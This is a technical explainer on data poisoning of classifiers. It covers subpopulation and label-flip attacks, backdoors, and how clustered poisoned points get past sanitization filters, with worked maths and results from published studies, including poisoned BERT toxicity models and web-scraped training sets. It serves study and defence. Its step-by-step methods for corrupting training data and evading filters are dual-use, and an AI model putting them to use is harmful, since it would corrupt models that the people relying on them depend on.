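# Data corruption aimed at particular classes, subpopulations or features, and why aggregate checks miss it

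## Targeted corruption and the terms used to describe it

In data poisoning, an adversary adds or alters training records so that a model trained on them behaves as the adversary wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both attacks made the whole system worse, but an adversary can also target one class, one group of people or one topic. A small number of records then does a lot of harm while barely changing the usual measures of quality.

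*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama et al., 2024) trained several language models to recognise toxic comments, using 269,037 comments from the public CivilComments dataset. The training data included 314 harmless comments about Buddhists. The researchers relabelled about 209 of these as "toxic" and changed nothing else in the data. BERT Medium's accuracy on new harmless comments about Buddhists then fell by 82 percentage points, while that of BERT Tiny, a much smaller model, fell by only 2. Such comments make up 0.12% of the training data. If their share of the test data is similar and accuracy on other comments doesn't change, the 82-point loss lowers overall accuracy by about a tenth of a point. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports overall accuracy for a comparable attack on a vehicle classifier. With 48 to 192 truck labels changed to "car", the classifier mistook about 95% of trucks for cars,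 while its overall accuracy stayed between 86.4% and 87.6%, compared with 87.6% before the attack.

### Where an adversary can reach the data

Building most classifiers involves collecting records, labeling them, computing features from them, splitting them into training, validation and test sets, training a model and evaluating it. An adversary can interfere at any of these stages.

An outsider can probably corrupt data most easily while it is being collected. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary with a few Reddit accounts could therefore have added pages to the training set. Many image datasets have a similar weakness because they are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains have expired. *SAGE* (Han,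 Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that someone who bought such domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

Labelling is often done by people outside the model developer's control. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines adversaries who can change only the labels. Its main example is FLIP, an attack that changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and none of the images. The trained model then assigned 99.7% of test images that carried a chosen visual pattern to the adversary's class, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), who poisoned the labels of chest X-rays in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, mention biased automatic labelling tools and clinicians with financial conflicts of interest as possible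 sources of corrupted medical labels.

Raw records are usually converted into features before a model uses them. For example, code turns a date of birth into an age band, or a pretrained network turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Whoever controls the code or network could change the values for selected records while the raw files and their labels stay correct. NIST counts third-party software libraries among the things an attacker may control.

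Corruption that enters a dataset before developers split it can end up in the data they use to check the model. Kulkarni and colleagues changed pneumonia labels to "no finding" in both the training and validation sets, and kept only the test set clean. They tracked training progress by the loss on the validation set, where the planted errors counted as correct answers.

An adversary who has compromised the training software can change labels in memory without editing the stored dataset. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), compromised training code flips the labels of one cluster of inputs during the last two passes over the data, and accuracy on all other inputs falls by at most 0.7%.

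An adversary with access to the test set could hide the damage to a targeted group by mislabeling that group in the test set or removing it. The damage can also be hidden if the group is missing by accident. In the X-ray study, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable age group on the study's own test set, but the damage to this group did not show up on two external X-ray collections because they included no patients that young.

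### Label noise and chosen errors

Real datasets contain unintentional labeling errors. Research on label noise classifies these errors by what their probability depends on. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping, while in class-conditional noise the chance depends on the true class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes both with a matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a record of true class i carries the label j.

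Suppose a dataset has 9,000 records of class A and 1,000 of class B. Two possible matrices, side by side:

| True class | Symmetric: labelled A | Symmetric: labelled B | Class-conditional: labelled A | Class-conditional: labelled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both matrices produce about 500 wrong labels, which is 5% of the data. Under symmetric noise, about 450 of them fall on class A and 50 on class B, so both classes keep 95% of their labels correct. Under the class-conditional matrix, all 500 fall on class B, and half of that class's labels are wrong.

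A matrix of this kind still treats all records of a class alike. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that in practice the chance of an error often depends on the input as well, as when a blurred photograph is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Such noise is called instance-dependent, and describing it requires, in effect, a separate matrix for every record. The noise in the comment experiment was instance-dependent. The flip probability was two thirds for harmless comments about Buddhists and zero for every other comment, which averages out to 0.08% over the full training set.

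*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) lists adversarial label noise as a separate type and notes that it had received comparatively little study. Someone chooses which records to corrupt, so the process need not be random, but the resulting data may look the same as data from an ordinary failure. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) simulates underdiagnosis, a familiar clinical problem, by labeling a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Kulkarni and colleagues made the same change as an attack, targeting one group at a time at rates from 5% to 100%. A check that finds too many wrong labels in a group is useful in either case, but it cannot establish intent.

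### Which inputs should fail

Jagielski and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the inputs on which the adversary wants more errors and the inputs on which the model should go on working as before. These two criteria are enough to separate the main kinds of attack, and the table follows their scheme.

| Attack | Error should rise on | Error should stay the same on |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All inputs | None |
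| Single-target | One input, or a short list fixed in advance | Every other input |
| Subpopulation | A naturally occurring group, including members the adversary has never seen | Every input outside the group |
| Backdoor | Inputs to which someone has added a trigger, such as a small patch on an image | Inputs without the trigger |

Terminology varies. NIST and many others call an indiscriminate attack an availability attack, because it makes the system useless to everyone. "Targeted poisoning" usually means poisoning aimed at a single target.

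A subpopulation attack falls between an indiscriminate attack and a single-target one. Jagielski and colleagues define the target with a filter function, which returns 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. The attack is single-target if the function returns 1 for only one input, and indiscriminate if it returns 1 for every input. In a subpopulation attack, the damage must extend to new members of the group, so the researchers measure it on test records that were not used to build the attack.

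Backdoors are closely related to this kind of corruption. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes the inputs that carry a trigger as a subpopulation that the adversary has constructed. A developer who separately tested harmless comments about Buddhists would see the failure, because such comments appear in ordinary test data. Splitting clean test data into groups would not expose a backdoor, however, because the data contain no triggers, as Han and colleagues note.

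According to NIST, indiscriminate attacks can usually be detected through standard performance metrics because they make those metrics much worse. The other attacks in the table, when successful, leave most predictions unchanged.

The word "concentrated" causes some confusion. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed poisoned points at a few distinct locations to get past data sanitization, the removal of anomalous-looking records before training. This concentrated attack had an indiscriminate goal, to raise the error on all the data, so it provides no direct evidence about harm to a subgroup.

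### Adding records, altering them, and what the attacker knows

An adversary may insert new records or alter existing ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also classifies attacks by whether they change labels, inputs or both. A label flip gives a record a wrong label without changing its features. A clean-label attack perturbs the features slightly and keeps the correct label, which makes the record much harder for a human inspector to catch.

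An adversary who can only add records needs more of them to reach a given ratio of wrong to right labels than one who can alter existing labels. Suppose the adversary wants wrong labels to outnumber right ones by two to one in a group of 314 correctly labeled records. Adding leaves all 314 correct records in place, so the attack takes 628 new ones. Flipping labels takes only about 209 changes, a third as many, because each flip also removes a correct label.

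Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, black-box if the attacker knows almost nothing and may only be able to submit queries, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes about the strongest attacker, one who knows the model's parameters at every step of training. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker can see the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They accept that a real attacker may know less, but argue that a defence should hold up even against one who knows all of this.

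Jagielski and colleagues assume much less. Their attacker never sees the training data and can only add to it, but has a separate dataset from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a comparable model. In most of their experiments the attacker also knows the victim's architecture, which makes the attack much more effective. On CIFAR-10, with one added point for each record in the group, error in the five worst-hit groups rose by an average of 61.6 percentage points when the attacker knew the architecture, and by 15.7 when the attacker had to choose the groups with a different network from the victim's. It may be easier to learn who belongs to the group. Kulkarni and colleagues note that models can predict demographic traits from medical images with high accuracy, so the attacker may not need a column for age or sex.

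### Rates, shares and damage

Let a clean training set contain n records, of which g belong to the targeted group, and let the adversary add m poisoned records aimed at that group. Three ratios describe the attack:

- the overall poisoning rate, ε = m/n
- the group share, π = g/n
- the group poisoning rate, α = m/g

Multiplying α by π cancels g and leaves m/n, so ε = απ.

If a dataset of 100,000 records contains a group of 500, and the adversary adds 500 poisoned points to that group, then π = 0.005, α = 1 and ε = 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. The group now has one poisoned point for every clean one, while the dataset as a whole has one for every 200 clean points. If the adversary had spread the same 500 points over all groups in proportion to their size, this group would have received two or three. By the same equation, reaching α = 1 against a group that makes up half the data would take 50,000 points.

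Published values of α are not always comparable, because papers define it differently. Jagielski and colleagues use the ratio just defined. Gupta and colleagues flip labels instead of adding records, and they divide the number of flipped records by the number of clean records left in the group. On the 314 comments, their α = 2 means that 209 labels are wrong and 105 are right. Dividing the 209 flipped records by the group's original size of 314 would give 0.67.

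Target damage, T, is the error rate of the poisoned model on the targeted group minus the error rate of a cleanly trained model on the same group. Collateral damage, C, is the same difference for all data outside the group. If poisoning raises the error rate on the group from 10% to 60%, T is 50 percentage points. A successful subpopulation attack has a large T and a C near zero. C can also be slightly negative. Jagielski and colleagues measured an average C of −0.29 percentage points in one experiment on film reviews, probably only because of randomness in training.

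T and C are conditional statistics, meaning that each is computed only on records that meet a condition, here being inside or outside the group. An aggregate statistic, such as overall accuracy, the mean of a feature or the share of records with a given label, is computed on the whole dataset. Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the test data, so a small group has little influence on it.

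A statistic that is conditional on one variable can still average the group that matters with others. In the X-ray study, the false negative rate is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model labels healthy. It is conditional on the disease, but when calculated over all patients it combines both sexes and all ages, so a sharp rise among girls could leave it almost unchanged. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore calculated it separately by sex, by age and by the two combined. Developers call a subset tested separately in this way a slice, whether they define it by recorded features or by clustering.

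## Placing poisoned points close together to pass anomaly filters

Data sanitization can stop attackers who haven't planned for it. Koh and colleagues ran existing poisoning attacks against five common sanitization filters, and the filters stopped every attack. They then designed three attacks to evade the filters. Even with the filters in place, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from about 3% to about 24% by adding 3% poisoned data.

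The attacks in these experiments target a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. If x is the record's features, θ the weights and y the label (+1 or −1), then the record's margin is yθ·x, which is positive when the prediction is right. Training a support vector machine (SVM) means finding the weights that minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθ·x), summed or averaged over the training data, plus a regularisation penalty on large weights. A record with a margin of 1 or more has zero hinge loss.

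Every experiment was an indiscriminate attack: the researchers measured average error on test data from the same distribution as the clean training data.

### The five filters

Each filter computes a reference from the full training set, including the poisoned points, and scores every record against it. It then removes the records with the highest scores in each class.

| Filter | Reference | Score of a record with features x and label y |
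|---|---|---|
| L2 | The mean of each class, μ₊ and μ₋ | ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance to the mean of the record's own class |
| Slab | The same two means | The absolute value of (μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y) |
| Loss | A classifier θ₀ that the defender trains on all the data | The loss of θ₀ on (x, y) |
| SVD | V, the main directions in the data | ‖x − VVᵀx‖, the part of the record outside those directions |
| k-nearest-neighbour | All the records | The distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour |

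*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced the slab filter. It considers only the direction between the two class means, on the reasoning that no other direction matters for telling the classes apart. The SVD filter uses singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of a dataset. Koh and colleagues kept the smallest number of directions that brought the normalised approximation error below 5%, and set k to 5 for the nearest-neighbour filter.

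The filters differ in how much a few extra records can change what they treat as normal. The nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss filters are sensitive, so a handful of new records in an empty region can make that region look normal. The L2 and slab filters depend only on class means, which a few records barely change.

### How a cluster gets through

The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to pass. Suppose six poisoned points have identical features. Each has five neighbours at distance zero, so its fifth-neighbour distance is zero, the lowest possible score, however far the six points are from the clean data. Five identical points would not be enough, because each one's fifth neighbour would be some other record. Attackers usually have far more than six points to place. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, so a 3% budget allows 124 points, or 62 at each of two locations.

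Clustering helps poisoned points pass the SVD filter because the decomposition finds directions with a large total squared length. If 62 points of length r all lie in one direction, they contribute 62r² to it, whereas 62 points in perpendicular directions contribute only r² to each. The filter is therefore much more likely to keep the clustered points' direction, and it then has little of their length left to score outside the directions it keeps.

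The loss filter trains its reference classifier on data that already contain the poison. A single odd point adds its loss to the total only once, so the classifier can fit it badly with little increase in the total. With 62 copies in one place, fitting one fits them all and reduces the total loss by 62 times as much. The copies then have a low loss and stay in the dataset. Placing copies together tends to get them past the SVD and loss filters but does not guarantee it, whereas it does guarantee the zero distance in the nearest-neighbour case.

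Placing poisoned points close together does little to get them past the L2 filter. If an attacker puts the whole 3% budget into one of two equally sized classes, that class gains six poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. If those points all sit together at distance d from the clean mean, they pull the class mean towards themselves by 0.06/1.06 of d, or about 5.7%. Points that started at twice the permitted distance are still at 1.89 times that distance, so the filter discards them. The attacker therefore has to keep the points inside the permitted region, which is a ball around each class mean for the L2 filter and the space between two parallel planes for the slab filter. Both regions are simple enough to write as constraints in an optimisation problem.

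### Why two locations are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that, for some common classifiers, an attacker can concentrate all the poison in a few places without weakening the attack. Their theorem covers a defender who discards every point outside a fixed permitted region and then trains a two-class SVM or logistic regression model. The permitted region for each class must be convex, meaning that any average of permitted points is also permitted. If some set of poisoned points leads this defender to a particular model, then a set of no greater total size with only two distinct points, one in each class, leads to the same model. The number of copies of each point may be fractional.

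The proof is easiest to follow for an SVM that minimises the summed hinge loss plus a fixed penalty. Training ends at weights where the gradients, each record's pull on the weights, cancel out. At those weights, a record with a margin below 1 contributes −yx to the total gradient, and a record with a margin above 1 contributes nothing.

The attacker can replace the m poisoned points that have label +1 and a margin below 1 with m copies of their average. The average is also a permitted point because the set of permitted points is convex. Its margin is the average of the old margins, so it is also below 1, and the m copies together contribute exactly what the original points did to the gradient. The attacker does the same for label −1 and drops any poisoned points that contributed nothing. The total gradient at the final weights is unchanged and the training problem is convex, so training ends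 at the same model.

For example, with weights (−0.5, 0.25), the positive points (3, 1) and (1, 3) have margins of −1.25 and 0.25 and together contribute −(4, 4). Their average, (2, 2), has a margin of −0.5, and two copies of it also contribute −(4, 4).

In logistic regression, every record pulls on the model at least slightly, and the pull is stronger when the record's margin is lower. The attacker therefore needs to replace the original poisoned points with copies of their weighted average, giving more weight to points with a stronger pull. One copy pulls at least as hard as the original points did on average, so the attack never needs more copies than there were original points.

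An attacker needs at most k(k−1) distinct poisoned points against an SVM with k classes. Each poisoned point affects the weights of its own label and of the highest-scoring wrong class, and the attacker can merge all points that share both. There are k possible labels and k−1 wrong classes for each, which gives 2 distinct points for two classes and 90 for ten.

Text data don't satisfy the convexity condition, because averaging a document that contains a word once with one that contains it twice gives a word count of 1.5, which no document can have. Koh and colleagues solved the problem with real numbers and then used randomized rounding, in which 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise.

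The theorem limits the number of locations, but says little about how many copies the attacker needs. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a minimum. Let w be the weights the attacker wants, g the average gradient of the clean data at w, and h the average gradient of the poisoned data there. Ignoring regularisation, training can stop at w only if

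g + εh = 0.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w·g = −ε(w·h). For logistic regression, no choice of poisoned points can bring w·h below about −0.28, so ε must be at least w·g/0.28. If w·g is 0.01, the attacker needs about 3.6% poison, and 3% can't produce that model wherever the attacker places the points. Since w·g is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights are scaled up, the clean data determine which bad models an attacker can reach with little poison.

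### Searching for damaging points

The attacker's full problem has one optimisation inside another, which makes it a bilevel problem:

- choose the poisoned points that maximise the trained model's loss on the test set;
- the trained model must be the one that minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned data together;
- every poisoned point must lie in the region that the filters permit.

To judge a candidate set of points, the attacker has to work out what the defender would learn from it. The attacker generally can't solve this problem exactly, but the two-point theorem means that approximate solutions take much less computation. Each Enron email has 5,166 word features, so the attacker would have to choose 640,584 numbers for 124 separate points, but only 10,332 for two.

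The influence attack adjusts the poisoned points in small steps. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the current data, estimates how a small change in each poisoned point would alter the test loss, moves the points in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any that have left the permitted region back into it. By the chain rule, the estimate is the product of the derivative of the test loss with respect to the weights and the derivative of the weights with respect to the poisoned points. The latter is difficult to compute, so the attacker uses influence functions to approximate it from the second derivatives of the training loss, which avoids retraining the model for every possible change. The method is still slow on large datasets, and it sometimes gets stuck at a solution that no small step improves.

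The other two attacks begin by choosing target weights that give a high error on the test set but a low error on the training data. Koh and colleagues call these weights decoy parameters. They obtained them by flipping labels, using many more wrong labels than the final attack could include. The attacks then look for a small number of poisoned points that lead the defender to learn those weights.

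The KKT attack, which takes its name from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, does this by making the gradients cancel at the decoy. For an SVM, let G be the gradient of the clean loss plus the penalty at the decoy weights. If the attacker spends a share ε₊ of the budget on a positive point x₊ and ε₋ on a negative point x₋, the gradients cancel when

ε₊x₊ − ε₋x₋ = G,

provided that both points have margins below 1. The attacker looks for permitted points that bring the two sides as close together as possible. For a fixed split of the budget this is a convex problem, and it involves no repeated training. If the two sides don't match exactly, the defender ends up at some other model, which the attacker hopes is similar to the decoy.

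Steinhardt and colleagues had introduced the min-max attack a year earlier. It replaces the test loss with the training loss on all the data, clean and poisoned, so the attacker tries to maximise the same quantity that the defender minimises. At each step, the algorithm finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the attack, and adjusts the model to fit that point better. It repeats this until it has added as many poisoned points as the attacker is allowed.

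The loss filter easily catches this attack in its original form, because the attack selects points with a high loss. Koh and colleagues avoided this by picking the most damaging points from among those with a low loss under a set of decoy parameters. If the defender then learns a model close to the decoy, the poisoned points also have a low loss under that model and pass the filter.

### Results on linear classifiers

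In the main experiments the attacker added 3% poisoned points and the defender's filter removed 5% of each class. On Enron this means that the defender discarded about 213 records while looking for 124. The results were:

| Dataset | Task | Error without poison | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | About 3% | Influence 18.3%, KKT 22.5%, min-max 23.7% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
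| MNIST | Handwritten digits, ten classes | 7.5% | 13.7%, with the loss filter |

Error rose most on the two text datasets. On Enron, the min-max attack added about 21 percentage points of error, or roughly seven points for each percent of poison. On ten-class MNIST, the increase was only about six points in total.

When Koh and colleagues left the poisoned points spread out instead of clustering them, the error on Enron stayed at or below 11% under the loss and SVD filters. Clustering therefore causes much of the damage under these two filters, as expected from the arguments about sensitivity.

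In these experiments, stronger regularisation could increase the damage from poisoning, even though it limits the influence of any one record. A flexible model can often fit a small cluster of poisoned points without changing its predictions elsewhere. A heavily regularised model is less able to do this, so the poisoned points keep distorting the whole decision boundary.

The attacks remained strong when Koh and colleagues withheld the test data from the attacker, but they did less damage when the attacker was wrong about how the defender would train the model. This is probably because the attacker's calculation depends on the exact loss function. A poisoned point with a margin just below 1 produces a gradient of maximum size under the hinge loss but only about 27% of the maximum under the logistic loss, so gradients that cancel exactly under one loss fail to cancel under the other.

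### Datasets that resist, and a ceiling on the damage

Koh and colleagues found two image datasets much harder to attack. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a pretrained network. Steinhardt and colleagues had already given a mathematical reason why both are hard to attack.

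Pick any weights θ, and suppose the defender's filter permits only points in some fixed region. Whatever points the attacker adds, the training loss at θ, measured per clean record, can't exceed

U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + ε × (highest loss of any permitted point at θ).

The defender picks the weights with the lowest training loss, so the loss after the attack can't exceed U(θ). Any θ gives a valid ceiling, and the θ that minimises U gives the lowest one. Misclassified records have a hinge loss of at least 1, so the ceiling on the average loss is also a ceiling on the error rate. As an invented example, if some θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and no permitted point has a loss above 0.2, then 30% poison can't push the loss above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the error rate is at most 8%.

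Steinhardt and colleagues computed upper limits on the error an attacker can cause for an SVM whose defender combines the L2 and slab filters and knows the true class means. With 30% poison, the certified limits were 7% error on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. The worst attack they found caused 4%. On IMDB, under the same kind of filter, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison. IMDB has 89,527 word features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The extra dimensions enlarge the region where poisoned points can pass the filter, without moving the two class means further apart.

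The certificates assume that the training loss is close to the test loss, that the filter doesn't remove clean records that matter, and that the loss function is convex, which rules out neural networks. Computing the ceiling also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the ceiling to assess a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

A real defender also doesn't know the true class means. When Steinhardt and colleagues computed them from the poisoned data, both datasets remained safe with up to 5% poison. With 30%, the error reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The earlier calculation for the L2 filter helps explain the difference. If an attacker puts 3% poison into one of two equal classes, the class mean moves 5.7% of the way to the poisoned points. With 30%, it moves 37.5% of the way. A shift that large also rotates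 the slab, which depends on the line between the means, so the filter accepts points far outside the original region.

### What happened with neural networks

The results on Enron and IMDB are from 2018 and cover linear models. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, adapted the improved min-max attack to neural networks and found that it barely worked. They then built a stronger attack, and an even stronger one a year later. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from 3% poison. The first three columns are for MNIST and the last is for CIFAR-10.

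| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, from Koh and colleagues | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 | Not run |
| Total gradient descent ascent (2022) | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 5.54 |
| Gradient canceling (2023) | About 23 | 6.10 | 9.55 | 13.73 |

The min-max attack relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. Decoys are also harder to obtain. When Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labelled images as there were clean ones, the accuracy of the two MNIST networks fell by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. A network trained on flipped labels is nearly as good as the original, so an attacker can't use it as a decoy.

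Their 2022 attack returns to the bilevel problem. The attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones without changing their labels, using an estimate of how the victim's weights will respond. The attack did modest damage, but the loss filter hardly reduced it. When the defender removed the 3% of training points with the highest loss, the accuracy drop shrank from 1.50 to 1.49 points on the three-layer network and from 1.11 to 1.10 on the convolutional one.

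This attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the victim model. Poisoned points that Lu and colleagues designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. But points designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points, slightly more than those designed against logistic regression itself.

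Gradient canceling is a refined KKT attack that works with any loss function. Lu and colleagues made their target model by directly changing a trained network's weights to reduce its accuracy, rather than by flipping labels. They limited the size of the change relative to the original weights, then adjusted the poisoned images until the gradients nearly cancelled at the new weights. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the target model was about 25 points less accurate than the clean one. The attack lowered accuracy by 9.55 points with 3% poison and by 20.1 points with 10%. By their formula, reaching the target model would take almost as many poisoned images as clean ones.

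The larger figures need a serious qualification because the attack could use pixel values outside the range of the clean images, and a simple range check would catch many such images. When the researchers clipped the values to the normal range, the drop for the convolutional network fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points, and a filter called Sever reduced it further to 4.36. That is still about four times the drop from the 2022 attack without any filter, so neural networks are not immune, but it is far smaller than the 21-point drop on Enron.

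The two-point theorem doesn't carry over either. Lu and colleagues proved that the number of distinct poisoned points must be at least the rank of the matrix formed by the clean data's average gradient for the network's final layer. With ten classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, this rank can be as high as nine. The number needed may be much larger because the earlier layers impose their own conditions.

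Neither attack clusters its points. Gradient canceling, for example, starts from a random sample of clean images and moves each one separately. The experiments show that poison can damage a neural network, but they don't test whether tightly clustered poison would do so and also get past a nearest-neighbour filter.

### Choosing which errors to cause

Koh and colleagues note that two of their attacks can be targeted. The influence attack raises the loss on whatever test set the attacker supplies. Someone who wanted a fake-news detector to approve every page from one website could supply pages from that site without changing the rest of the method. For the KKT attack, the attacker would choose a decoy that makes mistakes on those pages, and other researchers have since used the attack against subgroups in this way. The min-max attack can't be targeted like this because it maximises the loss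 on the training data as a whole and doesn't use a separate target set.

Supplying a target set is also not enough for a subpopulation attack, because the error everywhere else has to stay the same. The influence attack's objective does not include this requirement, so an attacker would have to add a term that penalises collateral damage. With the KKT attack, the attacker would have to find a decoy that errs only on the chosen group. Whether such a decoy can be reached with few poisoned points depends on the data and the group.

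## Attacking one subpopulation while leaving the rest intact

An attacker can corrupt a model's handling of one group by collecting records that resemble the group, giving them a wrong label and getting them into the training set. This requires no decoy model or bilevel search. Jagielski and colleagues published the attack in 2020 and revised the paper in 2021. They tested it on photographs, film reviews and census records, with neural networks typical of those years. The poisoning is simple, so most of the attacker's effort goes into choosing a group that the model can misclassify without making many other errors.

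### Building the attack

The researchers split each dataset into three parts with no records in common: a training set for the victim, an auxiliary set for the attacker and a test set. On CIFAR-10 the victim and the attacker had 25,000 images each, and 10,000 remained for testing. The attack then takes three steps:

1. The attacker divides the auxiliary set into candidate groups, each with its own filter function.
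2. The attacker picks one group.
3. The attacker takes members of that group from the auxiliary set, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training data.

In a task with more than two classes, the attacker gives every poisoned point the same wrong label, choosing the one that gives those points the highest loss. Using only one label matters because the correct label would otherwise far outnumber each wrong one. In an attack on a group of 126 CIFAR-10 images at α = 1, spreading the wrong labels evenly over the nine wrong classes would give each class 14, against 126 correct labels.

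The poisoned records are ordinary members of the group except for their labels. The victim therefore trains on two sets of very similar records with contradictory labels, and cannot tell from the data alone which set is genuine.

### Choosing by features or by clusters

Jagielski and colleagues compared two ways of defining groups. One, FeatureMatch, selects every record whose annotations, such as a person's race and age, match a chosen combination of values. The attacker needs annotated data but can target any group that the annotations describe. The researchers combined education, race and gender in UCI Adult, a set of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined race with four age bands in UTKFace, a set of face photographs for predicting gender.

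ClusterMatch doesn't need annotations. The attacker trains a network on the auxiliary set, runs each record through it, and takes the output of one layer, a list of numbers called the record's representation. The attacker compresses these representations to ten dimensions and sorts them into 100 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A new record belongs to the target group if its nearest cluster centre is that of the target cluster.

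The table shows the average target damage, in percentage points, over the five worst-hit groups. The UTKFace model is a pretrained VGG-16 network with only its last layer retrained, and the Adult model is a network with ten hidden units.

| Dataset | Method | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | FeatureMatch | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| UCI Adult | ClusterMatch | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
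| UTKFace | FeatureMatch | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| UTKFace | ClusterMatch | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 |

ClusterMatch did more damage on Adult at every rate, but on UTKFace only at α = 2. Part of its advantage may come from comparing only the five worst groups from each method. UTKFace has at most 20 annotated groups (five races by four age bands), so the five worst are at least a quarter of them, while the five worst of 100 clusters are only 5%. Even if both methods produced equally vulnerable groups on average, the larger pool would tend to contain more extreme cases.

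Better evidence for clustering comes from an experiment that kept the number of clusters at 100 and changed only the layer that supplied the representation. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost 18.7 points on its five worst groups when the researchers clustered the raw pixels, and 32.7 points when they clustered the last layer. Two photographs can have similar pixels but quite different representations in the network. In the last layer, images that the network treats alike lie close together, so wrong labels on some of them are more likely to affect predictions on the others. Varying the number of clusters from 50 to 400 made little difference, although at 400 some clusters had no members in the test set.

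Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on annotated groups. For a group that made up 3% of the training data, the largest model's accuracy fell by as much as 80 points on Adult, but only by about 35 points on the comment data and 25 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They suspect the difference comes from how directly the data show who belongs to the group. An Adult record lists a person's education and gender, and a comment contains words that hint at its subject, but with CelebA a network has to work out hair colour or age from pixels.

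A network can learn to distinguish a subpopulation without being trained to. The UTKFace models were trained to predict gender and received no information about race or age beyond the image, yet poisoning aimed at groups defined by race and age still affected them. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned these traits as a by-product.

### Why a separate group can fail alone

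Suppose a classifier labels each photograph by a majority vote of its 25 nearest neighbours in the training set. A group of 100 photographs is far from all the others, and an attacker adds 150 similar photographs with a wrong label. A new member of the group then has about 15 neighbours with the wrong label and 10 with the right one, so the classifier mislabels it. Photographs outside the group have no poisoned neighbours, so the classifier labels them as before.

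An attack needs more poisoned points and does more collateral damage when the group is poorly separated from other data. If the same 100 photographs are mixed evenly with 400 others that have the same correct label but don't belong to the group, only about six of a typical member's 25 neighbours have the wrong label, so the attack fails. The attacker would need more than 500 poisoned points to win the vote, and would then cause the 400 outsiders to be misclassified too.

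A sufficiently flexible neural network can also learn a separate answer for a particular region, although it doesn't use this kind of voting. Jagielski and colleagues proved that no purely algorithmic defence can protect a learner that determines each group's label from that group's records alone.

A linear classifier is much less flexible, because moving its one straight boundary to misclassify a group can also misclassify other data. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) studies this case with linear SVMs. It gives the example of a group that is hard to attack even though it lies near the boundary, because it has other, confidently classified data on all sides. No straight line can misclassify the group without also misclassifying some of its neighbours, and the correct labels of those neighbours pull the boundary back.

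Their attacks start from a target model that, like the decoys of Koh and colleagues, already makes the desired errors. The attacker can choose from many such models, and the choice greatly affects how many poisoned points the attack needs. In one two-dimensional example, the goal was to make the SVM misclassify half of a particular group. The attack needed 87 poisoned points with a target model that fitted the rest of the data well, but 647 with one that fitted it badly, because it also used points to reproduce errors unrelated to the goal.

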